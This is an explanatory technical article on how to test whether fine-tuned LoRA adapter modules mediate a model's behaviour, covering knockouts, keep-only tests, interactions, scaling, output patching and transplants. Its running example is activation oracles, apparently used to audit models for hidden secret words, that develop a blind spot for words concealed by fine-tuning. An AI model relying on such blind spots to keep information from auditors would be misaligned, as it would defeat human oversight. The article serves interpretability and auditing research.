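# Evidence standards for claiming that fine-tuned adapter modules mediate a model's behaviour

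## What adapter modules are and what it means for one to mediate a behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training that fits an existing language model to a task or a style of answering. One common method is to train an adapter, a set of small additions to some of the model's weight matrices, while leaving the original weights unchanged. Because the additions stay separate from the original weights, a researcher can switch some of them off, run the model again and compare the results. Interpretability researchers use this to work out which part of a network a learned behaviour depends on, and many describe the result in causal terms, saying that the additions in particular layers *mediate* the behaviour.

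Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, make such a claim about the middle of a 36-layer model, especially layers 18 to 23. They study activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations (the vectors of numbers that model computes on its way to an output). They fine-tuned a set of models to give clues about a secret word (*leaf*, *moon*, *wave*, *flag* or *book*) without saying it, and then trained oracles on those models' activations. The oracles were especially bad at spotting the word hidden in their own training material. In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret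 word.

To find where this blind spot arises, Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's updates six layers at a time and recorded the probability of the secret word at the point where the oracle gives its answer. The table shows that probability with all updates on, then the factor by which it changed when each range of layers was switched off. Each value is based on 20 sets of activations.

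| Secret word | All on | 0–5 off | 6–11 off | 12–17 off | 18–23 off | 24–29 off | 30–35 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.244 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| flag | 0.253 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| leaf | 0.143 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| moon | 0.364 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| wave | 0.126 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 2.24 | 2.97 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

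The claim would be false if switching off the same layers in an oracle without the blind spot raised the probability just as much. The updates in those layers would then be lowering the probability of secret words in general, which would not explain why one oracle misses one word. The experiment tested only oracles with the blind spot, each on its own word, so it does not rule this out. The claim would also be false if any disturbance of similar size in those layers had the same effect, regardless of what the updates had learned. The range is also less clear-cut than "18 to 23" suggests, because switching off layers 12 to 17 worked slightly better for *book* and almost as well for *moon*.

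### The parts of a transformer that an adapter changes

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. Every layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and each of these adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what is there. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the two steps of layer $l$ as

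$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1})), \qquad Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l)),$$

where $Z_l$ is the stream after the layer and Norm rescales the vectors.

Attention moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream by three weight matrices, the query, key and value projections. The queries and keys determine how much each position draws from the others, and the values determine what it draws. A fourth matrix, the output projection, turns the result into a vector that goes back into the stream. The MLP works on each position separately. In the gated form that many recent models use, the gate and up projections compute a long list of intermediate values, called neurons, and the down projection turns these into a vector that also goes back into the stream.

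That makes seven matrices per layer. Only the output and down projections write to the stream directly, so a change to any of the other five reaches it through one of those two. If the layer's input and other matrices stay fixed, a change to the value or up projection changes the stream in proportion to its size, whereas a change to the query, key or gate projection first passes through a nonlinear function. Every later layer then works on altered input, which is much of the reason it is hard to say what one update does.

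### LoRA and the count of modules

The usual adapter method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, training produces two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The adapted model then computes with

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

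The rank $r$ limits the update because $A$ responds to at most $r$ directions in the input and $B$ maps them to at most $r$ directions in the output. A low rank also leaves fewer entries to train. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an unrestricted update has about 16.8 million entries and a rank-64 update about half a million. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in a model whose matrices allowed a rank of 12,288. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. Dividing $\alpha$ by $r$ reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes, and with the usual optimiser, tuning $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate. Bersia and Gaintseva trained their oracles with $r = 64$ and $\alpha = 128$, which doubles the product $BA$.

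Training leaves $W_0$ unchanged, so if $B$ is set to zero, $BA$ is zero whatever $A$ contains and $W'$ equals $W_0$ exactly. This is also the state before the first training step, because $B$ starts at zero. Developers often merge the update into the base matrix for speed. They can subtract it later, but this may leave rounding errors, so a researcher who wants to recover the base matrix exactly does better to keep the two separate.

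The update to one matrix in one layer is a *module*, and the full set of modules is the *LoRA adapter*. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Bersia and Gaintseva adapted all seven projections in each layer of Qwen3-8B. The model has 36 layers (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), so the adapter has 36 × 7 = 252 modules, and their claim about layers 18 to 23 concerns 42 of them. Testing 252 modules one at a time is feasible, but they form 31,626 pairs and too many larger combinations to test them all.

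### Total, direct and indirect effects

The word "mediate" comes from causal inference. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, explains it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own influence on the disease. Let $x$ stand for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment. $Y_x$ is the outcome under treatment, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin, the mediator, that a patient would take under treatment. Averaging over patients, Pearl defines

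$$TE = E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*}),$$
$$NDE = E(Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*}),$$
$$NIE = E(Y_{x^*,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*}).$$

$TE$ is the total effect. For the natural direct effect, $NDE$, the doctor gives the drug but holds aspirin at the level the patient would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, $NIE$, the doctor withholds the drug but gives the amount of aspirin the patient would have taken with it.

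In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Elsewhere they need not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Assume also that aspirin alone does nothing. The total effect is then a full recovery, yet the direct effect is zero, because there is no aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero as well, because there is no drug. What does hold in general is

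$$TE(x,x^*) = NIE(x,x^*) - NDE(x^*,x),$$

with the direct effect taken for the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment. For this patient that gives 0 − (−1) = 1.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models, with neurons and attention heads as mediators. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave *he* a probability of about 3.1% and *she* about 22.4%, a *he*-to-*she* ratio of 0.14. Replacing *nurse* with *man* raised the ratio to 13.1, a total effect of about 92.6 as a proportional change. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept *nurse* in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes for *man*. A researcher can run the same prompt under any number of conditions, whereas a trial cannot observe one patient both with and without a drug. The direct and indirect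 effects in these experiments came close to adding up to the total, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a nonlinear model. That result is specific to those models and that bias measure, and cannot be assumed to hold for an adapter.

For an adapter, the treatment is switching it on. The reference condition is the *base model*, with every module off, and prompts take the place of patients. The outcome is a *readout*, a measured quantity that stands for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a token or a judge's score for generated text. Write $Y(S)$ for the average readout when the modules in a set $S$ are on and all others are off, and $F$ for the full set. Then

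$$T = Y(F) - Y(\varnothing), \qquad K(S) = Y(S) - Y(\varnothing), \qquad N(S) = Y(F) - Y(F \setminus S).$$

$T$ is the *total adapter effect*. $K(S)$ comes from a keep-only test, which turns off every module outside $S$, and measures how far $S$ is *sufficient* for the behaviour. It corresponds to Pearl's indirect effect through $S$. $N(S)$ comes from a knockout test, which turns off only $S$, and measures how far $S$ is *necessary*. Pearl's general identity becomes $T = K(S) + N(F \setminus S)$, so the total is the effect of $S$ alone plus the effect lost when all the other modules are turned off. $K(S)$ and $N(S)$ can differ for the same set. For example, if two modules work only as a pair, like the drug and the aspirin, each appears necessary in a knockout test but has no effect in a keep-only test.

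Redundancy can make a region of the network sufficient but not necessary. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares tests of necessity and sufficiency in a model fine-tuned for relevance ranking, and treats such regions as a sign that the network has duplicates. Keeping only the attention updates in a window within layers 10 to 18 recovered more than half of the adapter's gain in ranking quality. However, the MLP updates stayed on in those runs, so the attention updates were shown to suffice only when the MLP updates are also present.

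The full set $F$ carries the whole effect by construction, since an adapter changes nothing else. A mediation claim about a smaller set is a claim that it carries part of this effect. In the oracle experiment, the direction of the effect depends on which model the adapter is compared with. With all 252 modules off, the probability of the secret word, *leaf*, is close to zero because the base model has not learned to read activations. Relative to the base model, the adapter therefore raises the probability to 0.143, and layers 18 to 23 limit the increase, since the probability is about 0.29 without them. The blind spot exists only relative to another adapter, the one trained on the unmodified model. Anyone claiming that a module mediates a behaviour therefore has to specify which two models differ in that behaviour.

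The choice of readout matters just as much. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) reports keep-only tests on 60 games in ALFWorld, a text-based environment of household tasks, using two readouts, the share of games won and a score for a rule labelled A. The full adapter scored 0.90 on both. With only the attention modules on, the model won 0.77 of the games but scored 0.07 on the rule. With only the MLP modules on, it scored 0.92 on both. The attention modules therefore look close to sufficient for winning but nearly irrelevant to the rule.

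### Weights that hold a change and activations that pass it on

A mediator can be anything on the causal path between input and output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options. Whole layers are few and quick to search, but each does many things, and intervening on one tends to have side effects. Neurons are smaller units, though a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Directions that combine many neurons can be easier to interpret, but finding them requires an extra fitting procedure. Researchers must also choose whether to set the mediator to zero, an average, or the value from another input. This choice is partly arbitrary for an activation, but a module has a natural off value of zero, which gives back the base matrix.

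The mediator in an adapter study can be the module's update, which is a matter of weights, or the activations that the adapter changes. These support different claims. Take one matrix, with input $x$ in the base model and $x'$ in the adapted model. The difference between its two outputs is

$$h' - h = W_0(x' - x) + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx'.$$

The first term is the change from earlier layers that the frozen matrix passes on. The second is the change the module itself adds. If the matrix has no adapter, the second term is zero, but the first can still be large. So an MLP that fine-tuning left unchanged can still carry a learned behaviour forward, and may even be necessary for it.

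*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) places adapters only on the query, key and value projections of a 24-layer model, but measures how much both MLPs and attention contribute to LoRA's effect. A component's score is the absolute change in the probability of the adapted model's top token when a researcher intervenes on that component. Because the MLPs have no adapters, a high score for an MLP cannot mean that its weights hold anything learned in fine-tuning. It may not mean that the MLP passes on the adapters' changes either, because an intervention that removes an MLP's whole output also removes the part that comes from pretraining.

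Sun and colleagues built their method around this difference. They compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, using full sets of weights rather than adapters, on tasks such as answering entirely in capital letters. They copied either a component's activation or its weights from the tuned model into the base model, then measured how much of an internal signal for following the instruction came back. The two procedures picked out largely different components. Copying activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads made performance collapse, but restoring the heads alone recovered little. The early neurons did well on both tests. This suggests that the heads route a signal that the neurons' weights create, and tracing back from the heads supports that reading. For the capital-letters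 task in the smallest model, the neurons that feed the 20 leading heads overlapped by 51% on average with the neurons found by copying weights.

Even the term $BAx'$ depends on more than one module, because its input $x'$ reflects every adapted layer below. In a keep-only test, the module receives the base model's input instead, so it may add something quite different to the stream.

### Four statements of rising strength

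Four claims about a module are easy to confuse: that it changed in training, that information can be read from it, that disturbing it alters the behaviour, and that what it learned causes the behaviour.

How much a module changed in training is weak evidence that it mediates a behaviour, though researchers tend to look at this because almost every module changes. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026), a study of 38 adapters, found that the size of the updates rose steadily with the number of training steps and could not be used to identify what the training was for. The size of an update's weights is also a poor guide to how much it changes the layer's output. In *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026), two versions of a module's update had the same Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of the squared entries), but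 the mean squared size of what they added to the output differed by a median factor of 2.88.

Readability concerns what an observer can extract. *From LoRA to Language* projected the main directions of each update onto the model's vocabulary and found most of the ALFWorld command words at rank 1 in at least one place. It found them in every adapter it examined, so their presence does not distinguish one adapter from another. Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. Vig and colleagues object that a probe gives only a correlation, because the information may be present without the model using it. For example, at layer 33 a probe could identify the secret word far above chance in oracles that failed to say it.

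Switching a module off and seeing the behaviour change is causal evidence, and many studies stop there. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) zeroed the entries of $B$ that its scoring method ranked highest. Accuracy fell by up to 12.2 percentage points in a case where the whole adapter had added 21.6, and the paper takes this as causal confirmation that the scored parameters mediate the adapter's effect. They clearly matter to the adapted model's performance, but a knockout can also lower performance by disrupting what remains of the model. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a model without its MLP updates, but with its attention updates still on, did worse than the base model on one of three tasks. On that task, removing the MLP updates lowered performance by more than the whole adapter had raised it, so some of the loss must come from using the attention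 updates without the MLP updates they were trained with.

An adapter module *mediates* a behaviour when it carries part of the total adapter effect through what it learned in training. The effect must depend on that learned content, so that another change of the same size in the same place would not produce it. A knockout alone cannot establish this; it also takes a matched control, an intervention of equal size that lacks the content. Some searches end before a mediating module is identified. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) looked for a local cause of a mismatch in its LoRA models, found modest geometric overlap in a few upper-layer modules and no strong causal evidence from interventions, and did not attribute the mismatch to a particular module.

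### What auditing and repair require

An auditor who uses an activation oracle to look for hidden information gets little warning of a blind spot. On clue-giving prompts from the *leaf* model, the affected oracle put an average probability of 0.86 on its top answer and 0.28 on *leaf*. The oracle trained on the unmodified model put 0.80 on its top answer and 0.63 on *leaf*, so the less accurate oracle was more confident. Switching off the adapter modules in layers 18 to 23 before each audit would be sensible if those modules have learned to suppress the word. But if removing them merely makes any secret-sounding word more likely, the auditor will start to find secrets in models that have none.

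Repairing a model requires distinguishing the components that hold a change from those that only pass it on, because this determines which ones to edit. Sun and colleagues used their weight-based scores to merge several specialised models into one, choosing how much of each component to take from each model. Copying a component that only relays a signal would be a mistake for that purpose, and deleting one to remove a behaviour would also be a mistake. Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers disable attention heads, other heads sometimes take over their function, so the behaviour can survive the repair. Even if the behaviour disappears on the test prompts, the weights that produce the signal are still in the model, and later fine-tuning could give the signal another route to the output.

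## Removing, keeping and transplanting adapter modules

A researcher can test a module by switching it off, switching off everything else, weakening it in steps, overwriting the output of the block it belongs to, copying it into another model, or switching it off while holding later parts of the network fixed. These interventions leave different things unchanged, so two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same module.

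### Knockouts and keep-only tests

To run a knockout, a researcher records the fully adapted model's readout on a set of prompts, sets the matrix $B$ to zero in the chosen modules, runs the same prompts again and then restores $B$. The base weights and all other modules stay unchanged, and the fall in the readout is $N(S)$. Bersia and Gaintseva ran knockouts on six layers at a time. A keep-only test sets $B$ to zero everywhere except in the chosen modules, and the rise in the readout above the base model's is $K(S)$.

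Setting a LoRA adapter's $B$ matrix to zero removes only what fine-tuning added to a component, whereas zeroing the component's whole output would also remove what it learned in pretraining. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* returns components to their base weights for this reason. These tests examine an adapter that has already been trained, so they don't show whether an adapter confined to the same modules from the start could have learned the behaviour.

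Suppose an adapter has only two modules, and the behaviour appears in 10% of answers with both off and in 90% with both on. The modules could be redundant, so that either one alone brings the rate close to 90%, or they could work jointly, so that the rate stays close to 10% unless both are on.

| | Redundant case | Joint case |
|---|---|---|
| Both modules off | 10% | 10% |
| Only module 1 on | 85% | 15% |
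| Only module 2 on | 84% | 14% |
| Both modules on | 90% | 90% |
| Keep-only gain, module 1 | 75 points | 5 points |
| Keep-only gain, module 2 | 74 points | 4 points |
| Knockout loss, module 1 | 6 points | 76 points |
| Knockout loss, module 2 | 5 points | 75 points |
| Shapley value, module 1 | 40.5 points | 40.5 points |
| Shapley value, module 2 | 39.5 points | 39.5 points |

Someone who ran only knockouts in the redundant case would see losses of 6 and 5 points out of a total effect of 80, and might conclude that neither module matters. Running only keep-only tests in the joint case would show gains of 5 and 4 points and could lead to the same conclusion. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the redundant case as an OR gate, where one working input is enough, so removing a single input changes nothing. It describes the joint case as an AND gate, where every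 input is needed, so restoring a single input changes nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that removal tests recover every part of an AND gate but miss parts of an OR gate, and that restoration tests do the reverse. Both kinds of test recover inputs whose effects add up. These two papers swap activations between prompts rather than switching off modules, but the same logic applies.

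The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, looks like a way to avoid choosing between the tests. It averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. With two modules there are only two orders. Module 1 contributes its keep-only gain if it joins first and its knockout loss if it joins last, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[K(1) + N(1)\right].$$

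That is (75 + 6)/2 in the redundant case and (5 + 76)/2 in the joint case, or 40.5 points both times. The average hides the difference between the cases. Subtracting brings it out:

$$I = N(1) - K(1) = Y(\{1,2\}) - Y(\{1\}) - Y(\{2\}) + Y(\varnothing).$$

This interaction is −69 points in the redundant case and +71 in the joint case, and it would be zero if the two effects were additive. A researcher therefore needs to run both tests and should report both results instead of their average.

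With three or more modules, both tests can miss a module's role. Suppose the behaviour needs module 3 together with either module 1 or module 2. Keeping only module 1 doesn't produce the behaviour, because module 3 is off, and knocking out only module 1 doesn't remove it, because modules 2 and 3 are still on. Module 1 therefore scores zero on both tests, although knocking out modules 1 and 2 together would reveal its role. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that this problem arises in practice with activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. In a well-studied circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences about two people with the right name, patching one component at a time missed some components and overstated the importance of others, because their effects depended on the state of the rest. Ranking components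 by their individual effects can therefore miss mechanisms that only a search over combinations would find.

Searching every possible group of modules is infeasible, so researchers choose groups by position, matrix type or a score. *RSRA* (2026) scored modules before fine-tuning by how sensitive the model's representations were to them. After fine-tuning, it removed the updates of the top, middle and bottom 10% in turn, leaving the others on. Removing the top group raised the test loss most on all six tasks. This supports the ranking as a whole, but it cannot show which modules within the top group matter or whether they depend on each other.

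### Two adapter studies that used both tests

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* added rank-one modules to all seven matrices in each layer of a 32-billion-parameter model, 448 modules in total, and trained them on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The study first removed one module at a time and measured the KL divergence, which is how far the model's next-token probabilities move from those of the fully adapted model. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP modules had larger effects than attention modules, and those on the gate projection had the largest average effect. KL divergence counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to reasoning, so the ranking is only indirect evidence of which modules help the model solve problems.

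The study then removed all the attention updates, and separately all the MLP updates, and scored the model on three benchmarks. Since there are only two groups, removing one is the same as keeping only the other, so a single set of scores covers both the removal and keep-only tests.

| Benchmark | Base model | Attention updates only | MLP updates only | Full adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 23.3% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
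| MATH500 | 83.4% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 58.1% |

The study's conclusion that the MLP updates drive most of the improvement fits only one of three benchmarks, even allowing for imprecise figures on the other two. On MATH500, the MLP updates alone add 6.6 points, the attention updates alone add 1.0, and the full adapter adds exactly their sum. On GPQA-Diamond, the two groups add 2.5 and 1.5 points separately but 9.1 together, so more than half of the gain depends on having both. On AIME'24, 23.3 of the 26.7 points gained depend on having both. The AIME'24 figures are rough because scores move in steps of one problem in 30, and the separate gains on GPQA-Diamond amount to only five questions and three.

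The relevance-ranking study used RankLLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model that scores how well a passage answers a search query. The researchers took released checkpoints with adapters in every layer and returned chosen attention matrices to their base values. Their results therefore concern switching off parts of a finished adapter, although wording such as "restricting LoRA attention updates" to a region could suggest that they trained a separate adapter for each region. They used 50 queries, each with one relevant passage and 99 random ones, and measured ranking quality by NDCG, a score that reaches 1 when the relevant passage always comes first. The base model scored 0.199, and the model with the full adapter scored 0.911.

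Keeping the attention updates in a single window within layers 10 to 18 gained more than 0.4, and omitting the window from layers 13 to 18 caused the largest fall. The middle layers therefore stand out on both tests. The results for later layers are less clear. Keeping single heads in layers 25 to 32 helped, but for several heads from layer 19 onwards, restoring the base weights slightly improved performance. The study treats this kind of pattern, where updates are sufficient but not necessary, as redundancy. In a second RankLLaMA checkpoint, trained to rank whole documents, keeping roughly layers 7 to 16 recovered over 70% of the gain.

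The study left the MLP updates on in every keep-only run but measured gains from a base model with no updates, so the rise of 0.4 includes whatever the MLP updates achieve by themselves. Keeping one attention layer at a time gave nearly the same gain at almost every layer, with layers 14 and 29 as exceptions. A large shared contribution from the MLP updates would produce this pattern. A run with the MLP updates on and all the attention updates off would be a better baseline. Without it, a region can look sufficient when most of the improvement comes from elsewhere, and regions that look redundant may not duplicate each other.

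### Scaling a module between 0 and 1

A knockout compares two settings of a module. To see what happens in between, a researcher multiplies the update by a factor $\lambda$,

$$W' = W_0 + \lambda\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

and lowers $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 in steps, with everything else on. The direction of the update stays the same and only its strength changes. If the readout falls in a straight line, each part of the update's strength contributes equally. If it stays level and then drops, the rest of the network can tolerate a weakened module up to some point. In the redundant case above, the readout would end only 6 points lower when module 1 reached zero, so the researcher would also have to scale both modules together.

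*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats a deletion as one point on a scale of doses. It calculates the dose a component receives when a researcher sets it to zero or to its dataset average, and where that dose lies relative to the component's normal range. If a later component becomes more active after a deletion, it may be a backup that starts working only when the first one is gone, or it may have been responding in proportion to the first one all along. A single deletion can't distinguish the two, but over several doses the proportional response gives a straight line and the backup gives a bend.

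Sun and colleagues found a threshold of this sort when they disabled the early neurons that their weight-based method ranked highest. Performance collapsed abruptly once they had disabled a fairly small set, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The effects of later neurons were closer to additive. However, a bend in the curve does not prove that there is a backup, because an update to the query, key or gate projection passes through a nonlinear function inside its own block, which could also cause a bend.

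Small steps in $\lambda$ limit interactions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the interaction part of a component's measured effect grows with the distance between its normal and substituted activations, and is negligible where the model behaves almost linearly between them. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.9 should therefore isolate one module's own effect more cleanly than removing the module would. However, the estimate applies only near the fully adapted model, and a module with a redundant partner could still show almost no effect.

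### Overwriting a block's output

A researcher can also leave the weights alone and replace a block's output. The researcher runs the base model on a prompt and records the output of, say, the attention block in layer 20 at every position. In a second run, with the whole adapter on, the researcher replaces that block's output with the recording, and the later layers compute from the replaced output. The two runs must process the same tokens, so for generated text the researcher has to fix the text in advance.

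At a given matrix, knocking out a module removes only its own term, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx'$, whereas overwriting the block's output with the base model's also removes $W_0(x'-x)$, the change passed on from earlier layers. If overwriting destroys the behaviour but knocking out all of the block's modules does not, the block passes on a change that other modules made.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) identifies when editing weights is equivalent to replacing an output. For a single component that writes to the residual stream, deleting a direction from its output matrix gives exactly the same network state as deleting that direction's contribution from its output, because the matrix's input comes from earlier in the network and the edit cannot alter it. For the same reason, switching off an update on an output or down projection is equivalent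 to replacing the projection's output with $W_0x'$, where $W_0$ is the base matrix and $x'$ is its input in the adapted model. A recording from the base model gives $W_0x$ instead, where $x$ is the input in the base model, and the difference between the two is the part that other modules contributed.

Khemais also shows that copying an activation from another prompt and deleting it measure different quantities. Suppose a model answers yes when the sum of two components is positive. Each component contributes 1 on the first prompt, so the answer is yes, and −0.5 on the second, so the answer is no. Copying either component's value from the first prompt into the second gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer to yes. Deleting either component from the second prompt leaves −0.5, so the answer is still no. The results differ because the effect of copying depends on the difference between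 the component's values on the two prompts, while the effect of deletion depends on its value on only one. A study that copies activations for one module and deletes them for another therefore cannot compare the two scores.

### Transplanting weights into another model

Weight Patching, the method that Sun and colleagues used to copy weights into the base model, works on one attention head or MLP neuron at a time and leaves all the other base weights in place. For an attention head it copies the parts of the query and output projections that belong to that head, and leaves out the keys and values because several heads may share them. For an MLP neuron it copies the neuron's column of the gate projection, its column of the up projection and its row of the down projection. The score for a component $c$ is

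$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{c}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right],$$

where $M_{\text{base}}^{c}$ is the base model with the copied weights and $F$ measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer points in an "instruction" direction. Sun and colleagues obtained that direction by subtracting the tuned model's activations on prompts without the instruction from those on matching prompts with it. A score of 0 means that the transplant restored none of the internal signal, and 1 means that it restored all of it. Because the prompt is the same throughout, the comparison does not depend on finding a suitable second prompt.

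Testing every neuron this way took about 20 days on three graphics cards for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 28 seconds for a gradient-based approximation. The two methods agreed on only 49% of that model's top 1,000 neurons, against 80% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The approximation can therefore produce a list of candidates, which researchers still need to confirm with the exact transplant.

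Transplanting a whole LoRA module into the base model is the same as the keep-only test, since both leave the base model plus that one module. It becomes a different test when the transplanted piece is smaller than a module or the recipient is not the base model. The blind spot in Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles is a difference between two adapters, so a researcher could take the modules in layers 18 to 23 of the oracle that misses *leaf* and use them to replace the same modules in the oracle trained on the unmodified model. If the recipient stopped naming *leaf* but still named the other words, that would be good evidence that those modules hold the blind spot. The recipient might also get worse simply because its remaining modules were not trained with the transplanted ones. Transplanting the same layers from the *moon* oracle would show how much of the decline comes from this mismatch.

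### Freezing suspected mediators downstream

After a knockout shows that a module matters, a researcher can test which later components carry its effect to the output. The researcher records those components' values in the fully adapted model, switches the module off, and holds the components at the recorded values. If the behaviour returns, the module was acting through them.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) ran a careful version of this test on a transformer trained on sky surveys. The model has no adapter, but the same method can be applied to adapters. The model estimates a galaxy's redshift, a stand-in for its distance, and does better with images ($R^2$ = 0.931) than with brightness measurements alone (0.869). Zhang and colleagues traced most of this advantage to one attention head, Head 3 in the first of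 12 blocks. Setting its output to zero lowered $R^2$ by 0.052, compared with 0.003 for the next most important head in the block. For the keep-only version, they replaced the block's other 11 heads with their average outputs, and $R^2$ was still 0.928.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for later heads that might relay Head 3's effect. A screen of all 144 heads and follow-up knockouts left four candidates. They first tested these with path patching, a method also used in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, which changes the connection between two components while leaving other connections alone. They removed Head 3's output from what one later head received and let every other head receive it as usual. Cutting the connection to any one candidate reproduced at most 7% of Head 3's effect, compared with at most 0.2% for control heads. The candidates' own outputs changed by 79% to 105% of their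 normal size, so large changes in these outputs had little effect on the prediction.

Path patching cuts one connection at a time, and the candidates might still relay the effect together. Zhang and colleagues therefore switched off Head 3 while freezing all four, and computed the mediated fraction

$$M = 1 - \frac{\Delta R^2(\text{Head 3 off, later heads frozen})}{\Delta R^2(\text{Head 3 off})}.$$

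$M$ is 1 if freezing the heads prevents the whole loss and 0 if it prevents none. In the dustiest fifth of the galaxies, where Head 3 matters most, $M$ was 0.030 (interval −0.006 to 0.064). Freezing four control heads from the same blocks, chosen for their low predicted importance, gave −0.041 (interval −0.051 to −0.032), which means the loss grew by about 4%. Freezing the control heads therefore changed the loss by about as much as freezing the candidates, so 0.030 is no evidence that the candidates relay anything. Without the controls, a reader could easily mistake it for a small but real effect. The search covered only attention heads, so the effect may still travel through MLPs, through many weak connections or directly along the residual stream.

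In an adapter study, the natural candidates are the blocks just after the module. If layers 18 to 23 of an oracle lower the probability of *leaf* through their effect on layers 24 to 29, freezing the outputs of those later layers should keep the probability low even with the earlier updates off.

### Compensation by later layers

All these tests assume that the rest of the network behaves much as before, which is often untrue. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. This was surprising because the models had been trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and so encourages backups to develop. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for individual attention heads across several model families and sizes, especially for heads in later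 layers. The correct token's final score generally fell, but by less than the direct contribution lost from the head, so the repair was incomplete.

Some self-repair happens without a backup component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that Rushing and Nanda trace part of the effect to layer normalisation. If removing a component makes the residual stream smaller, the next normalisation step scales up whatever remains. An adapter module's measured effect could shrink in the same way, even if no other module has learned anything similar. The two-component sum above also looks like self-repair because removing either component leaves the answer unchanged, but nothing in it reacts to the removal.

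Zhang and colleagues show how a knockout can mislead. Head 1 in the first block was the best place to read a galaxy's extent (how spread out it is), yet zeroing that head changed $R^2$ by less than 0.002. The model clearly uses extent, since replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness cut $R^2$ from 0.931 to 0.556. The other 11 heads also carried this information. When Zhang and colleagues erased the direction that encoded extent from the whole block's output, a probe could read it again after the next block's attention step. The erasure still lowered the accuracy of a later redshift probe by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control erasure, so what remained did not fully replace what was erased.

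*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a way to find backups. It removes a main set of components $\mathcal{S}$, then measures how much more a candidate $u$ matters than it did before:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S}\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}),$$

where $z$ is the model's output scores with the subscripted components removed, $z_0$ is the output of the intact model, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change. A dormant backup has a small effect at first and a large one after the main set has gone. Apply the idea to percentages in the two-module example, with module 1 as the main set. In the redundant case, removing module 2 costs 5 points while module 1 is on and 74 once it is off, a score of +69. In the joint case the cost falls from 75 points to 4, a score of −71. The method does not need to test every pair, but it can find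 only the backups of a set that someone has already identified.

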